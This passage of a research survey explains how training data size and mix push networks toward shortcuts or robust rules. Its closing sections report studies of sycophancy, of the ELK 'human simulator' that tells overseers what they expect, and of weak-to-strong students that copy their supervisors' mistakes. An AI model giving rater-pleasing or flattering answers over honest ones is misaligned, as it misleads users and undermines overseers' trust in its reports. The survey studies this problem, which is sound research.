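In *Critical Data Size of Language Models from a Grokking Perspective*, Zhu, Fu and colleagues (2024) looked for similar thresholds in text. They trained one-layer transformers to classify film reviews as positive or negative. To produce grokking, they made the starting weights ten times larger than usual, used weak weight decay and turned off dropout, a common safeguard against memorising.

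With these settings, a network fitted its training reviews early but stayed at chance on new ones for about 350,000 updates, then jumped to about 87% accuracy. The smallest datasets gave about 67% accuracy and larger ones about 80%. Accuracy changed much more gradually with dataset size than in arithmetic. On a larger set of business reviews, cutting the data by 90% lowered accuracy by only about five percentage points. A biomedical question task showed a similar but noisier pattern.

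Zhu and colleagues define the critical size as the smallest dataset that reaches a chosen test accuracy, while Varma and colleagues define it as the dataset size at which two circuits are equally efficient. Most classifiers improve with more data, so a gradual rise in accuracy is weak evidence that a model has switched solutions. To show a switch, researchers would have to identify the competing solutions in the review networks, as Nanda and colleagues did for arithmetic.

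Larger networks needed more data to generalise well in these experiments, which agrees with Raventós and colleagues' finding that larger regression networks had higher task-diversity thresholds. But Zhu and colleagues caution that their simplified setup differs greatly from the training of large language models, where larger models usually do better on the same data.

### Dropping the word-overlap shortcut

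A network that memorises arithmetic fails on held-out equations, but a shortcut is harder to notice because it works on most held-out examples. For example, a model may predict that one sentence implies another if they share most of their words, as in the earlier pair about the doctor and the lawyer. Bandel, Goldberg and Elazar (2022), in *Lexical Generalization Improves with Larger Models and Longer Training*, tested whether models drop this shortcut when fine-tuned for longer.

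They used sentence pairs with high word overlap. In half of them the shortcut gives the right answer, and in the other half the wrong one. The figures below are median accuracies over six runs:

| Model | Passes over the data | Standard test | Shortcut right | Shortcut wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 1 | 83.8% | 97.3% | 3.6% |
| BERT-base | 6 | 84.5% | 62.0% | 43.5% |
| RoBERTa-base | 1 | 85.9% | 99.4% | 9.7% |
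| RoBERTa-base | 6 | 87.1% | 98.0% | 76.8% |

RoBERTa, a successor to BERT that trained on more text, largely replaced the shortcut with something better, though this hardly showed on the standard test. BERT-base also relied less on word overlap, but it didn't learn a good replacement. Its average over the two halves rose only from about 50% to 53%, roughly what guessing would give.

Counterexamples made up less than 0.1% of the training data. Six passes over the data gave the models more opportunities to learn from them, but the effect varied by task. In paraphrase detection, RoBERTa-large improved only from 19.0% to 23.9% on pairs where the shortcut fails.

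Bandel and colleagues also found that larger models relied less on the shortcut. They suspect that much of this advantage comes from pretraining, which would mean the data a model sees before fine-tuning affect which rule it adopts.

### Knowing grammar and relying on it

Warstadt, Zhang and colleagues (2020) studied this effect of pretraining in *Learning Which Features Matter*. They pretrained RoBERTa models on 1 million, 10 million, 100 million and 1 billion words, with three models at each size, and compared them with the published RoBERTa-base, which had trained on about 30 billion words.

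They then fine-tuned every model on ambiguous tasks, in which the labels fit both a grammatical rule and a surface rule. In one task, the grammatical rule was to accept sentences whose main verb ends in "-ing", and the surface rule was to accept sentences containing "the". Simplified examples look like this:

| Use | Sentence | Grammatical rule | Surface rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | A dog is chasing the cat. | Accept | Accept |
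| Training | A dog chased some cat. | Reject | Reject |
| Test | A dog is chasing some cat. | Accept | Reject |
| Test | A dog chased the cat. | Reject | Accept |

The 20 ambiguous tasks paired four grammatical features with five surface features. Warstadt and colleagues also ran control tasks with only one rule to learn. If a model passes the control for a grammatical feature but follows the surface rule in the ambiguous task, it can represent the grammatical feature but does not use it there.

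Most models, even those with little pretraining, passed most controls. The exceptions were the controls for two grammatical features, which models needed about 100 million words to represent well. But in the ambiguous tasks, every model pretrained on up to 1 billion words mostly followed surface rules. Only RoBERTa-base often followed grammatical rules, and it still followed surface rules much of the time.

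To measure the strength of the preference, the researchers replaced a small share of the 10,000 training sentences with ones that fitted only the grammatical rule:

| Pretraining words | Share of such sentences at which grammar began to win |
|---|---|
| 1 million | No full change, even at 1% |
| 10 million and 100 million | Between 0.3% and 1% |
| 1 billion | Between 0.1% and 0.3% |
| About 30 billion | Already mixed at 0% |

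With more pretraining, models therefore needed fewer counterexamples to switch rules. In Bayesian terms, pretraining acts like a prior for fine-tuning. It determines which rule the model learns when the labels fit both, and how much contrary evidence it takes to change that rule.

The preference also depended on the surface feature. Most models ignored sentence length even without counterexamples, but they strongly preferred a rule based on capital letters. Any single estimate of how many words of training data models need before they "prefer grammar" is therefore an average across surface features with very different results.

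The figure of 30 billion words is also uncertain because Warstadt and colleagues tested nothing between 1 billion and 30 billion. The kind of text changed along with the amount in that last step, since RoBERTa-base, the 30-billion-word model, had trained on news and web text as well as the encyclopedia articles and books in the smaller datasets.

### Which sentences decide the rule

Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis (2024), in *Sometimes I am a Tree*, varied the kind of text while holding its amount fixed. They trained small transformers to turn statements into questions. For "My unicorn does move the dogs that do wait", one can move either the first auxiliary verb or the main one to the front, since both are the first "does". The two rules disagree on "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move":

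- The linear rule moves the first auxiliary: "Doesn't my unicorn who sing does move?"
- The hierarchical rule moves the main auxiliary: "Does my unicorn who doesn't sing move?"

All the training questions fitted both rules. The networks also practised copying statements, and Qin and colleagues varied only these statements. In some, a clause such as "who doesn't sing" came between the subject, "the unicorn", and its verb, which linguists call centre embedding. In others, extra clauses came at the end.

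Every network reached 100% accuracy on ordinary held-out questions. None of the 50 seeds learned the hierarchical rule when the training data had no centre-embedded statements to copy, but most did when all the statements were centre-embedded. The statements did not show how to form a question, so they gave no direct evidence for either rule. But predicting the words of a centre-embedded sentence requires tracking which verb belongs to which noun, and the same information identifies the main auxiliary. The hierarchical rule is probably easier to learn when copying the statements already requires most of the same computation.

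Qin and colleagues call the presence of centre embedding *data complexity*, which is a property of sentences and has nothing to do with $\lambda$. They measured diversity separately, as the number of distinct sentence structures among 50,000 copied statements:

| Distinct structures | Result with centre-embedded statements |
|---|---|
| Fewer than 5 | Stable training, but the hierarchical rule works only on familiar structures |
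| 5 to 20 | Accuracy on the test questions swings up and down during training |
| At least 50 | Networks reliably settle on the hierarchical rule |

When 99% of the statements had no centre embedding, the same three stages appeared, but the most diverse data led to the *linear* rule. Diversity therefore determined whether a network learned a general rule, but which rule it learned depended on the kind of sentence in the data. A developer who adds more varied data may get a model that follows the wrong rule more consistently.

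### A different crossover for each seed

Networks trained on the same mixture of both kinds of statement learned opposite rules depending on the random seed. Runs that settled scored close to either 0% or 100% on the test questions, while others kept moving between the two. Training loss and ordinary accuracy were similar across seeds, so these measures didn't distinguish the runs. At the extremes of the mixture, most seeds produced the same rule.

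Varma and colleagues also found that networks with different seeds learned versions of the same circuit that differed in efficiency, so each run had its own critical dataset size. They used this variation to find runs in which the two circuits were evenly matched.

The crossover formula gives a single $n^*$ for an idealised learner. For networks trained by gradient descent, a prediction should instead give the *share of runs* that will have switched at each amount of data. For example, if individual crossovers are spread evenly between 1,500 and 2,000 examples, one run in five will have switched by 1,600. As in the exam-question experiment, the average over runs would hide any abrupt changes in single runs. A developer also can't tell from the average crossover whether a particular run has switched.

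Testing a few runs may not help much either. If one run in ten adopts a different rule, the chance that none of five runs adopts it is 59%, compared with about 0.5% for 50 runs. Training 50 seeds is practical for a small grammar network but not for a large language model. Even in the RoBERTa study, the result for 30 billion words comes from a single pretrained model. If a model's behavior is still oscillating, the outcome also depends on when training stops.

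### How data select a heuristic or an algorithm

Two theoretical papers from 2025 derive whether a model learns a shortcut or a general algorithm by analysing gradient descent, without assuming a Bayesian learner. *From Shortcut to Induction Head* (Kawata, Song and colleagues, 2025) studies a task in which a trigger symbol appears twice in a sequence and the network must repeat the symbol that followed it the first time. In training, the number of irrelevant symbols before the first trigger, $\ell$, always equals the number between the answer and the second trigger. The answer is therefore always at position $\ell+2$, halfway to the second trigger at position $2\ell+3$.

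A network can learn this positional shortcut, or it can learn an *induction head*, an attention head that finds the earlier trigger and copies whatever came next. Both fit every training sequence, but only the induction head works when the two gaps differ. Kawata and colleagues prove that the outcome depends on

$$R = \frac{\max_\ell\, q_\ell/\ell}{\sum_\ell q_\ell/\ell}$$

where $q_\ell$ is the share of training sequences with gap $\ell$. If every sequence has the same gap, $R = 1$. If gaps from 3 to 8 are equally common, $R$ is about 0.27. When $R$ is low enough, the network learns the induction head. When it is too high, the network fails on some sequences with unequal gaps. With more possible triggers, $R$ must be lower.

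The shortcut needs a separate link for each gap, such as from position 9 to position 5 or from position 11 to position 6. Only sequences with that gap strengthen the link, whereas every sequence strengthens the induction head. A greater variety of gaps therefore favours the induction head, even though no training example contradicts the shortcut. The theorem holds with unlimited data, so adding more sequences with the same few gaps would never remove the shortcut.

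The proof covers a one-layer transformer that receives each preceding symbol as part of its input and is trained with one large step for each of its two weight matrices. In a three-layer transformer with ordinary training, greater variety had the same effect, but the transition was less sharp.

Ye, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity*, find that some additional data can favour the shortcut instead. They trained two-layer transformers to tell which points in a random network of 20 points are connected by some path. The transformers were almost perfect on similar networks but failed on nearly every example of two separate chains of ten points. The transformers had learned a heuristic, predicting that two points are connected if both have many links.

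Ye and colleagues prove that a simplified transformer with $L$ layers can follow paths of at most $3^L$ steps. Two layers can therefore follow nine steps, exactly enough for the chains. But the training data also included longer paths. The model could not connect their endpoints by following links, so it could lower its loss on them only by using the heuristic. Examples with disconnected points penalise the heuristic, and the balance between these examples and the longer paths determines which solution grows. This part of the proof assumes non-negative weights that treat all points alike.

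Standard two-layer transformers generalised to the chains when their training data excluded paths longer than nine steps. In the simplified model, a small share of longer paths did no harm, but removing too many paths did. A one-layer model that can follow three steps failed on three-step paths if its training data stopped at two. The best training set included the hardest examples that the model could solve by the general algorithm, but few or no harder ones. Adding harder examples can therefore strengthen a shortcut. In an image experiment by Marty and colleagues, simply adding more data first helped and then hurt.

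## When further data moves a model away from the robust rule

Marty and colleagues use a theory of learning as data compression to explain how more data can first help and then hurt. The theory covers training data from several *environments*, which are sources, such as different hospitals, that each have their own accidental correlations. A robust rule uses only features that predict the label in the same way in every environment. It may fit the training data better than a crude shortcut, but worse than a rule that identifies an input's environment and uses the correlations specific to it. As its dataset grows, a learner could then move from the shortcut to the robust rule, and later from the robust rule to the environment-specific one.

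### Two-part description length

Suppose a sender has to transmit the labels of $N$ examples to a receiver who already has the inputs. The sender can describe a model first and then use its predictions to encode the labels. A label that the model gives a probability of one half takes 1 bit, and a label that it gives a probability of 0.9 takes about 0.15 bits. The total length of the message is

$$J(p) = L(p) + \sum_{i=1}^{N} -\log_2 p(y_i \mid x_i)$$

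where $L(p)$ is the number of bits needed to describe the model $p$. On average over datasets of size $N$, the sum equals $N(H + D(p))$. Here $H$ is the number of bits per label that even a perfect model would need, because the inputs may not fully determine the labels. $D(p)$ is the number of *excess* bits per label that the model needs because its probabilities differ from the true ones. Since $H$ is the same for every model, the shortest message comes from the model with the smallest value of

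$$L(p) + N\,D(p)$$

This is the same kind of trade-off as in the Bayesian crossover formula, but with a fixed complexity penalty, as in Wurgaft and colleagues' model.

Each model's total is a straight line that starts at $L$ and rises by $D$ per example. A model that is simple but inaccurate starts low and rises steeply. Here is an example with three invented rules:

| Rule | Bits to describe | Excess bits per label | Total at 1,000 examples | Total at 100,000 | Total at 2,000,000 |
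|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortcut | 500 | 0.30 | 800 | 30,500 | 600,500 |
| Robust rule | 5,000 | 0.05 | 5,050 | 10,000 | 105,000 |
| Environment-specific rule | 50,000 | 0 | 50,000 | 50,000 | 50,000 |

The robust rule takes 4,500 more bits to describe than the shortcut but saves 0.25 bits per label, so it gives a shorter message above $4{,}500/0.25 = 18{,}000$ examples. The environment-specific rule takes 45,000 more bits to describe than the robust rule but saves another 0.05 bits per label, so it gives a shorter message than the robust rule above $45{,}000/0.05 = 900{,}000$ examples. The robust rule gives the shortest message only between these two sizes, which Marty and colleagues call $N_{\min}$ and $N_{\max}$.

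There may be no range of dataset sizes in which the learner chooses the robust rule. If that rule took 45,000 bits to describe, it would never give the shortest message, and the learner would switch directly from the shortcut to the environment-specific rule at 165,000 examples. But if the environment-specific rule fit the data no better than the robust one, the range would have no upper limit.

### Coloured digits with watermarks

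To test the theory, Marty and colleagues built a task from 280,000 images of handwritten digits. The network has to say whether a digit is at least 5. Every image belongs to one of two environments and can carry three kinds of clue:

- **Digit shape** is the robust feature. The researchers made it less predictive by flipping a share of the labels.
- **Colour** is the shortcut. In one environment, red means "at least 5" and green means "less than 5", and in the other the colours are reversed. The more unequal the environments are in size, the better colour predicts the label overall.
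- **A watermark** identifies the environment. It is a pattern of 32 pixels along the right edge, and each environment has its own bank of patterns. A larger bank makes this clue more complex, because a network has to memorise more patterns to use it.

A network can use the watermark to identify the environment, and therefore which label each colour indicates there, although the watermark alone carries no information about the digit. Because the researchers chose the colours after flipping labels, colour and watermark together always predict the recorded label, even when the digit's shape indicates the other one. This rule fails in an environment with unfamiliar watermarks.

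They studied two main settings:

| | Shortcut against robust rule | Robust rule against environment-specific rule |
|---|---|---|
| Sizes of the environments | 75% and 25% | 50% each |
| Flipped labels | None | 15% |
| Watermarks | None | 50 patterns per environment |
| Simpler rule | Colour, right 75% of the time | Digit shape, right at most 85% of the time |
| More complex rule | Digit shape, right up to 100% of the time | Colour with watermark, right up to 100% of the time |

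Relying on colour in the first setting adds at least about 0.81 excess bits per label, and relying on digit shape in the second adds at least about 0.61. The more complex rule can in principle reduce the excess to zero in both settings.

The networks were small, with two hidden layers and about 850,000 weights. For each dataset size, the researchers trained networks from scratch until they stopped improving, and averaged results over ten runs for datasets of up to 500 images and three runs for larger ones. Unlike the polygon and gridworld experiments, this design isolates the effect of dataset size, so it comes close to a direct test of a crossover formula.

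### Measuring the cost of a rule

The researchers estimated the bits per label from the loss on held-out images. Estimating the bits needed to describe a network is harder. Writing out every weight gives a number too large to be useful, as *The Description Length of Deep Learning Models* (Blier and Ollivier, 2018) showed with a standard set of 60,000 digit images. Listing the labels without a model takes 199,000 bits, while the weights of a good classifier took more than 8.6 million.

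They got a far shorter message with *prequential coding*, in which the sender never transmits the weights. Sender and receiver agree in advance on an untrained network and a training procedure. The sender encodes a first block of labels as if every answer were equally likely. Both sides train the network on that block, and the sender uses the trained network to encode the next block. They repeat this until the receiver has all the labels and can train an identical final network. The message encoding both the labels and the network took 4,100 bits.

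To isolate the network's share of the message, Marty and colleagues subtract the bits that the final network $p_N$ would have needed for the same labels:

$$L(p_N) \approx \sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[-\log_2 p_i(y_i \mid x_i) + \log_2 p_N(y_i \mid x_i)\right]$$

Here $p_i$ is the network trained on the examples before the $i$-th. The description length is the area between the learning curve, which plots loss against the number of examples, and the curve's final level. For instance, if a network needs 1 bit per label for the first 1,000 examples, 0.5 for the next 1,000 and 0.1 after that, its description length is $900 + 400 = 1{,}300$ bits. By this measure, a rule is simple if the network can learn it from few examples.

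The researchers measured each rule by shuffling all the other features, so that only one feature could predict the label. They also included half-learned versions of each rule, which have shorter descriptions but fit the data less well. The predicted crossover is the dataset size at which the shortest description switches from one feature to another.

These bit counts are approximate. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) points out that prequential coding relies on a heuristic argument to separate a model's structure from noise. Its estimates are typically larger than those from a more rigorous method, though the two correlate well. Supporting the heuristic, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) prove in *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* that for networks that fit their training labels almost perfectly, the excess is on average an upper bound on the description length of the trained weights.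 If the method overestimated every rule's description length by the same factor, all the predicted crossovers would be too late by that factor. Uneven errors could change the predicted order of the rules.

The measure also depends on the learner, since it records how fast this kind of network learns each feature. The experiment therefore tests whether researchers can predict the outcome of a competition between features from how networks learn each one alone. It is weaker evidence that networks prefer short descriptions in any absolute sense.

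### Predicted and observed crossovers

Marty and colleagues measured which feature the networks relied on in two ways. They tested the networks on images in which only one feature matched the label, and they shuffled one feature at a time across ordinary test images to see how far accuracy fell. If shuffling the colours lowers accuracy by 30 points and shuffling the digit shapes lowers it by 5, the network relies mostly on colour. The observed crossover is the dataset size at which the accuracy drop from shuffling one feature overtakes the drop from shuffling the other.

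In the setting without watermarks, networks relied on colour when trained on few images and on digit shape when trained on many. In the setting with watermarks, reliance on digit shape peaked at intermediate dataset sizes and then fell as the networks began to use the watermarks. The extra images came from the same two environments in the same proportions, so quantity alone was enough to move the networks away from digit shape, the robust rule. The lower and upper limits on the dataset sizes that favoured digit shape come from different settings, and no single series of networks went from the colour shortcut to digit shape and then to watermarks.

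The crossovers also moved as the theory predicts when the researchers changed the task. Making colour less reliable led networks to switch to digit shape at smaller dataset sizes. Flipping more labels made them switch from digit shape to the watermarks sooner, while larger watermark banks delayed that switch. Across all configurations, the correlation between predicted and observed crossovers was 0.976. The plotted points also lie close to the line where predicted and observed sizes are equal, which a high correlation alone would not guarantee.

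The prediction was less accurate about how the networks would switch. An ideal compressor drops one feature entirely when it adopts another, whereas the real networks switched gradually over a range of dataset sizes and used both features around the crossover. Marty and colleagues suggest that a hybrid rule may give the shortest description near the crossover. Their calculation excluded hybrid rules because each candidate used a separate set of features.

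### When a shortcut slows the learning of the true rule

Measuring each feature alone could also miss interference between features. LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026), in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, analyse a two-layer network whose correct answer depends on whether two of its inputs differ. Neither of these inputs predicts the answer by itself, but a third input agrees with it in most training examples. They prove that gradient descent learns this shortcut first, and that the stronger the shortcut becomes, the more it holds back the true rule. The trained network is right on almost all examples where the shortcut works and wrong on almost all where it fails. This happens even when there are roughly enough training examples to learn the true rule in the absence of a shortcut.

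The proof assumes that counterexamples become vanishingly rare as inputs get longer. Rare counterexamples would also delay the switch in the compression account, because the shortcut would then require few excess bits per label. But the compression account has no term for one feature slowing the learning of another, so it may predict the switch too early when a shortcut is very strong. When counterexamples made up a fixed share of the data, LaBonte and Muthukumar found preliminary evidence that the network eventually learns the true rule in a separate group of units while keeping the shortcut. That would fit the mixed reliance in the digit networks.

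### From small images to real data

Each point on a learning curve requires training a network from scratch, so Marty and colleagues used only small networks and 32 × 32 images. They knew all the rival rules in advance and could shuffle each feature independently. In real data, many overlapping features each partially predict the label, and Marty and colleagues acknowledge that there may be no single dominant feature.

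Chest X-rays provide a more realistic case, though the evidence is less direct. In *When More is Less*, Compton, Zhang and colleagues (2023) trained networks to detect diseases using images from one or two hospital datasets. They split the test images into four groups, by hospital and by whether disease was present, and recorded the accuracy on the worst group. Adding the second dataset lowered this accuracy in 43% of 108 comparisons, even though the test included images from the second hospital.

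They attribute this to diseases being more common in some datasets than in others. Pneumonia, for example, appears in 6.8% of one dataset's images and 1.3% of another's. A network trained on both can improve its guesses by recognising which hospital an image came from. In 37 of the 47 comparisons where results got worse, accuracy rose for the groups that this shortcut labels correctly and fell for the others.

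This differs from the watermark result because the mix of data changed as well as the amount. When Compton and colleagues kept the total number of images fixed, adding the second source did harm in 51% of comparisons, so the extra images had been helping. The harm came from a correlation that appeared only when the two hospitals' data were combined. Marty and colleagues expect more diverse environments to favour the robust rule by making shortcuts less predictive, but a new environment can also introduce a shortcut, as it did with the X-rays.

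Marty and colleagues conclude that limiting the training data can sometimes protect a robust rule. To choose the limit, however, a developer would have to know the rival rules and how complex each one is. A limit set too low would leave the model with the shortcut. The results with larger watermark banks suggest making the environment harder to recognise instead, which makes the undesirable rule more complex without reducing the training data.

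### Whether pretraining makes the robust rule cheaper

The number of bits needed to describe a rule depends on what the model has already learned. Marty and colleagues suggest that pretraining on diverse data teaches a model some of the structure that a robust rule needs, so it can adopt that rule after fewer fine-tuning examples. In the invented example, shortening the robust rule's description from 5,000 bits to 1,000 would lower $N_{\min}$ from 18,000 to 2,000 and raise $N_{\max}$ from 900,000 to 980,000.

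They did not test this, and pretraining could also reduce the number of bits needed to encode the environment-specific rule. If that number fell from 50,000 to 10,000, the upper limit would drop to 180,000. The robust rule would then both appear and disappear earlier.

Some evidence suggests that pretraining makes useful features easier to extract. *When Do You Need Billions of Words of Pretraining Data?* (2020) measured how many bits a small classifier needs to extract linguistic features from a language model's internal activity. Most of the reduction in bits came from the first 100 million words of pretraining. But the total includes the bits needed to encode the labels as well as those needed to describe the classifier, and the classifier's share did not fall consistently across tasks.

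Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, offer a way to test the suggestion more directly. They apply prequential coding to fine-tuning, starting from the pretrained weights, so the result counts only the predictive information fine-tuning adds. They developed the measure to distinguish bringing out an ability a model already has from teaching it a new one. Researchers could use it to compare the description lengths of a robust rule and its rivals before and after pretraining, but the paper contains only theory and toy models and does not make that comparison.

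Experiments with people suggest that earlier learning can also make a complex rule harder to adopt. In *Curriculum unlearning in humans and neural networks*, Rubruck, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked 207 people to sort pictures of bugs into good and bad. One feature, such as wing shape, gave the right answer for six of the eight bugs, and the other two were exceptions. Among people who saw all the bugs in mixed order, reliance on the simple rule alone peaked at 47.6% in the third of five blocks of trials. In the final test, 44.4% applied the rule with its exceptions.

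This resembles the move from colour to digit shape, but not the later loss of a robust rule, because the exceptions were part of the correct answer. The additional data also came from more trials with the same eight bugs. A table of all eight answers takes only 8 bits, so an ideal compressor would stop using the simple rule after about seven trials. The people took far longer, which again shows that the number of bits needed to encode a rule depends on the learner.

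The order of the trials also mattered, although everyone saw each bug equally often overall. When exceptions became more frequent over time, 65.3% of people applied the rule with its exceptions in the final test, compared with 19.4% when exceptions became less frequent. A formula that depends only on the number of examples cannot explain this difference.

In a second experiment with 1,027 people, Rubruck and colleagues first had everyone practice on different bugs, using either a one-feature rule or a rule that combined two features. Among those who then saw the new bugs in mixed order, 41.7% of the one-feature group had learned the rule with its exceptions by the last block, compared with 51.4% of the two-feature group. Small networks trained on the same sequences of bugs showed a similar but smaller effect. At the end of training, they classified 70.8% of exceptions correctly after one-feature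 practice and 73.8% after two-feature practice.

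## Honest answers and answers that please the rater

In the watermark experiment, the most complex rule fitted the labels best because it recognised which environment an image came from. When people supply the labels, a model can similarly improve its fit by learning which questions those people get wrong and reproducing their errors. It then has a lower training loss than a model that answers correctly, because the loss only measures agreement with the labels.

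### Honesty, sycophancy and copied mistakes

In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) call a model *honest* if it reports what it believes to be true. An honest answer can be false if the model is mistaken. *Sycophancy* means agreeing with or flattering a user at the expense of accuracy. The *rater* is the person or program that judges answers during training, and is usually not the user. *Rater prediction* means giving the answer the rater would mark as correct, even when the rater is wrong.

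Suppose a user asks when a bridge opened and suggests 1931. The model's stored information indicates 1932, but the raters rely on a faulty reference book that gives 1933. The honest answer is 1932, the sycophantic answer is 1931, and a rater-predicting model would answer 1933. Few experiments distinguish all three behaviors. Rater prediction leads to sycophancy if the raters reward agreement with users, but sycophancy can also have other causes.

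### The diamond and the camera

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes the problem with a thought experiment. An AI system operates a vault full of complicated machinery to protect a diamond, and the owner watches through a camera. One part of the system, the predictor, forecasts what the camera will show after any sequence of actions. The owner wants to add a *reporter*, which uses the predictor's internal information to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" People train the reporter on simple cases where they are confident of the answer.

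Two different reporters would do well in this training:

- The *direct translator* takes the predictor's information about where the diamond is and puts it into human terms.
- The *human simulator* takes only the actions and the video, works out what a person would conclude from them, and gives that as its answer.

If a thief takes the diamond and makes the camera show a convincing fake, the direct translator answers "no" and the human simulator answers "yes".

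As long as people label every training case correctly, the two reporters have identical losses. Christiano and colleagues say it isn't obvious which one gradient descent would find. This tie is like the one between the two bracket rules, but harder to break, because the reporters disagree only in cases where people are wrong. Adding such cases with human labels would favour the human simulator.

Even one human mistake in the training labels breaks the tie in favor of the wrong solution, the human simulator. It fits the labels better because it reproduces the mistake and the direct translator does not.

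### The value of a predictable mistake

The compression formula from the previous section shows how much data this advantage needs to take effect. Suppose the answers are yes or no, and the rater is wrong on 5% of questions in a way that a good enough model of the rater could predict. An honest model can do no better than give each of its answers a probability of 95%. Its average excess cost per label is

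$$-0.05\log_2 0.05 - 0.95\log_2 0.95 \approx 0.286 \text{ bits}$$

A perfect rater-predictor has no excess cost. If it takes 10,000 more bits to describe than the honest model, it gives the shorter message above $10{,}000/0.286 \approx 35{,}000$ labels. The crossover depends on the error rate:

| Predictable errors | Excess bits per label for the honest model | Crossover |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | Never |
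| 0.1% | 0.011 | About 877,000 labels |
| 1% | 0.081 | About 124,000 labels |
| 5% | 0.286 | About 35,000 labels |
| 10% | 0.469 | About 21,000 labels |

More careful labelling therefore delays the crossover but does not prevent it. Cutting labelling errors from 5% to 1% delays it by a factor of about 3.5.

Random errors do not have this effect. If the rater errs on a random 5% of questions, no model can predict which ones, so the honest model and the rater-predictor both need 0.286 bits per label. The honest model is simpler, so it stays ahead however much data there is. If half of the errors are predictable and half are random, the rater-predictor needs about 0.119 fewer bits per label than the honest model and overtakes it at about 84,000 labels.

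The figure of 10,000 bits is invented, and even its sign is uncertain. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results*, a follow-up to the thought experiment, discusses cases in which the human simulator is much simpler than the direct translator. The simulator would then have the advantage from the first label, so there would be no crossover. This might be true of language models, since they have already learned a great deal about how people think from human writing. But pretraining also teaches them a great deal about the world, which makes honest answers easier to learn too.

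### Strong students with weak supervisors

Burns and colleagues, at OpenAI, tested the idea by letting a small language model play the part of the fallible human. They fine-tuned the small model on correct answers and had it label new examples. They then fine-tuned a much larger model, the student, on those labels. For comparison, they fine-tuned another copy of the larger model on correct labels, which gives a ceiling. They measured success as the *performance gap recovered*:

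$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{student} - \text{supervisor}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{supervisor}}$$

If the supervisor scores 60%, the ceiling is 90%, and the student scores 75%, the PGR is 50%. A student that copied its supervisor exactly, including its mistakes, would have a PGR of zero.

The models came from the GPT-4 family and spanned seven orders of magnitude in pretraining compute. The tasks were 22 language classification datasets, chess puzzles, and predicting which of two ChatGPT responses people prefer. Students almost always outperformed their supervisors. On the language tasks, the largest student recovered about 25% of the gap even with the smallest supervisor, but on the preference task, students usually recovered only about 10%.

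When the student was much larger than its supervisor, its accuracy against the correct labels often rose at first and then fell, well before the end of a single pass through the data. The student was apparently learning patterns in the supervisor's mistakes. It was not memorising individual labels, because it had not seen any example twice. Stopping at the best moment would have raised the PGR by about 15 percentage points on the language tasks and about 5 on the preference task. Burns and colleagues used correct labels to find that moment, which nobody could do if only flawed labels existed. Stopping according to the flawed labels lost about 10 of the 15 points on the language tasks.

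The crossover account predicts this order, with correct answers first and copied mistakes later. Training used each example only once, so dataset size and training length grew together, and the result can't separate their effects.

Agreement between student and supervisor is further evidence of copying. If a supervisor is right 70% of the time, a student that is always right agrees with it on 70% of questions. If the student agrees on 80%, the two must share mistakes on at least 10% of questions. Agreement was often noticeably higher than the supervisor's accuracy. However, some shared mistakes may come from questions that are hard for both models rather than from imitation.

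Larger students shared fewer of their supervisor's mistakes, although they had more capacity to fit them. In the regression and urn experiments, by contrast, larger networks memorised more readily. Larger models may make fewer mistakes of their own. It may also be hard for a large model to reproduce a small model's errors from limited data, which would make rater prediction hard to learn. Initial tests with artificial errors are consistent with the second explanation, as students generalised better when the errors were harder to imitate.

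Burns and colleagues reduced the copying by adding a *confidence loss*, a term that rewards the student for confident predictions even when they contradict the labels. For the largest student and smallest supervisor, the median PGR on the language tasks rose from about 25% to nearly 80%. The further gain from stopping training at the ideal point shrank from 15 points to about 5. In a few settings, the student matched the correct answers better than the labels it was trained on. The method was slightly harmful for smaller students, and it depends on the student's initial tendency being correct. If a student already tended to predict its rater, the same term would presumably strengthen that tendency.

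The experiment may also make honesty look easier than it will be. As Burns and colleagues point out, a large model is unlikely to have learned how a small model errs, whereas future models will probably represent human behavior well. The pretraining text also contained many correct human answers to questions like those in the experiment. No such answers would exist for tasks beyond human ability.

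### When more labels help and then hurt

*From Linear to Nonlinear* (Oh, Song and Yun, 2025) analyses a case simple enough to prove results about. Each input contains easy clues, hard clues or both, along with random noise. The supervisor is a linear network that can use only the easy clues, so it guesses on inputs that have only hard ones. The student has two layers and can use both kinds.

The student can surpass its supervisor because some inputs contain both an easy clue and a hard one. The supervisor labels these inputs correctly from the easy clue, and the student learns from those labels what the hard clue means. Oh and colleagues prove that, with abundant data, the student gives the true answer for every training example at a certain early point in training, including the examples the supervisor mislabelled.

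They observed what happens afterwards in simulations but did not prove it. With 20,000 examples, the student's accuracy rose to nearly 100%, then fell back towards the supervisor's 85% as the student fitted the wrong labels. They explain informally that once the student fits the correctly labelled examples, those examples hardly affect the weights, so the mislabelled ones dominate training and undo what the student learned about the hard clues.

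A second experiment varied dataset size while keeping the number of updates at 300. The student had to tell odd from even handwritten digits, some of them darkened to make them hard to read:

| Training images | Supervisor's accuracy | Student's accuracy | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 86.1% | 84.6% | −1.4 |
| 1,000 | 85.9% | 88.3% | +2.4 |
| 1,500 | 86.4% | 88.5% | +2.0 |
| 2,000 | 86.7% | 87.4% | +0.8 |
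| 2,500 | 85.9% | 86.6% | +0.7 |

The student's advantage rises and then shrinks, as one would expect if the student first learns the task from additional labels and then learns the supervisor's mistakes. But the decline could be due to chance, because each figure is an average of only five runs, and the student's accuracy varied between runs with a standard deviation of 1.2 to 4 points.

### Better labels and better descriptions of the rater

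One remedy is to discard doubtful labels. In *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?*, Shi, Cheng and colleagues (2025) had a weak model answer each mathematics question ten times and kept only the questions on which its answers mostly agreed. They fine-tuned a strong model on these, used it to answer the discarded questions, and added its most consistent answers to the training set. When the strong model was a Llama 3 model with 70 billion weights, its accuracy on a set of competition problems rose from 18.2% with unfiltered labels to about 34% with filtered labels and 35.2% with its own answers added.

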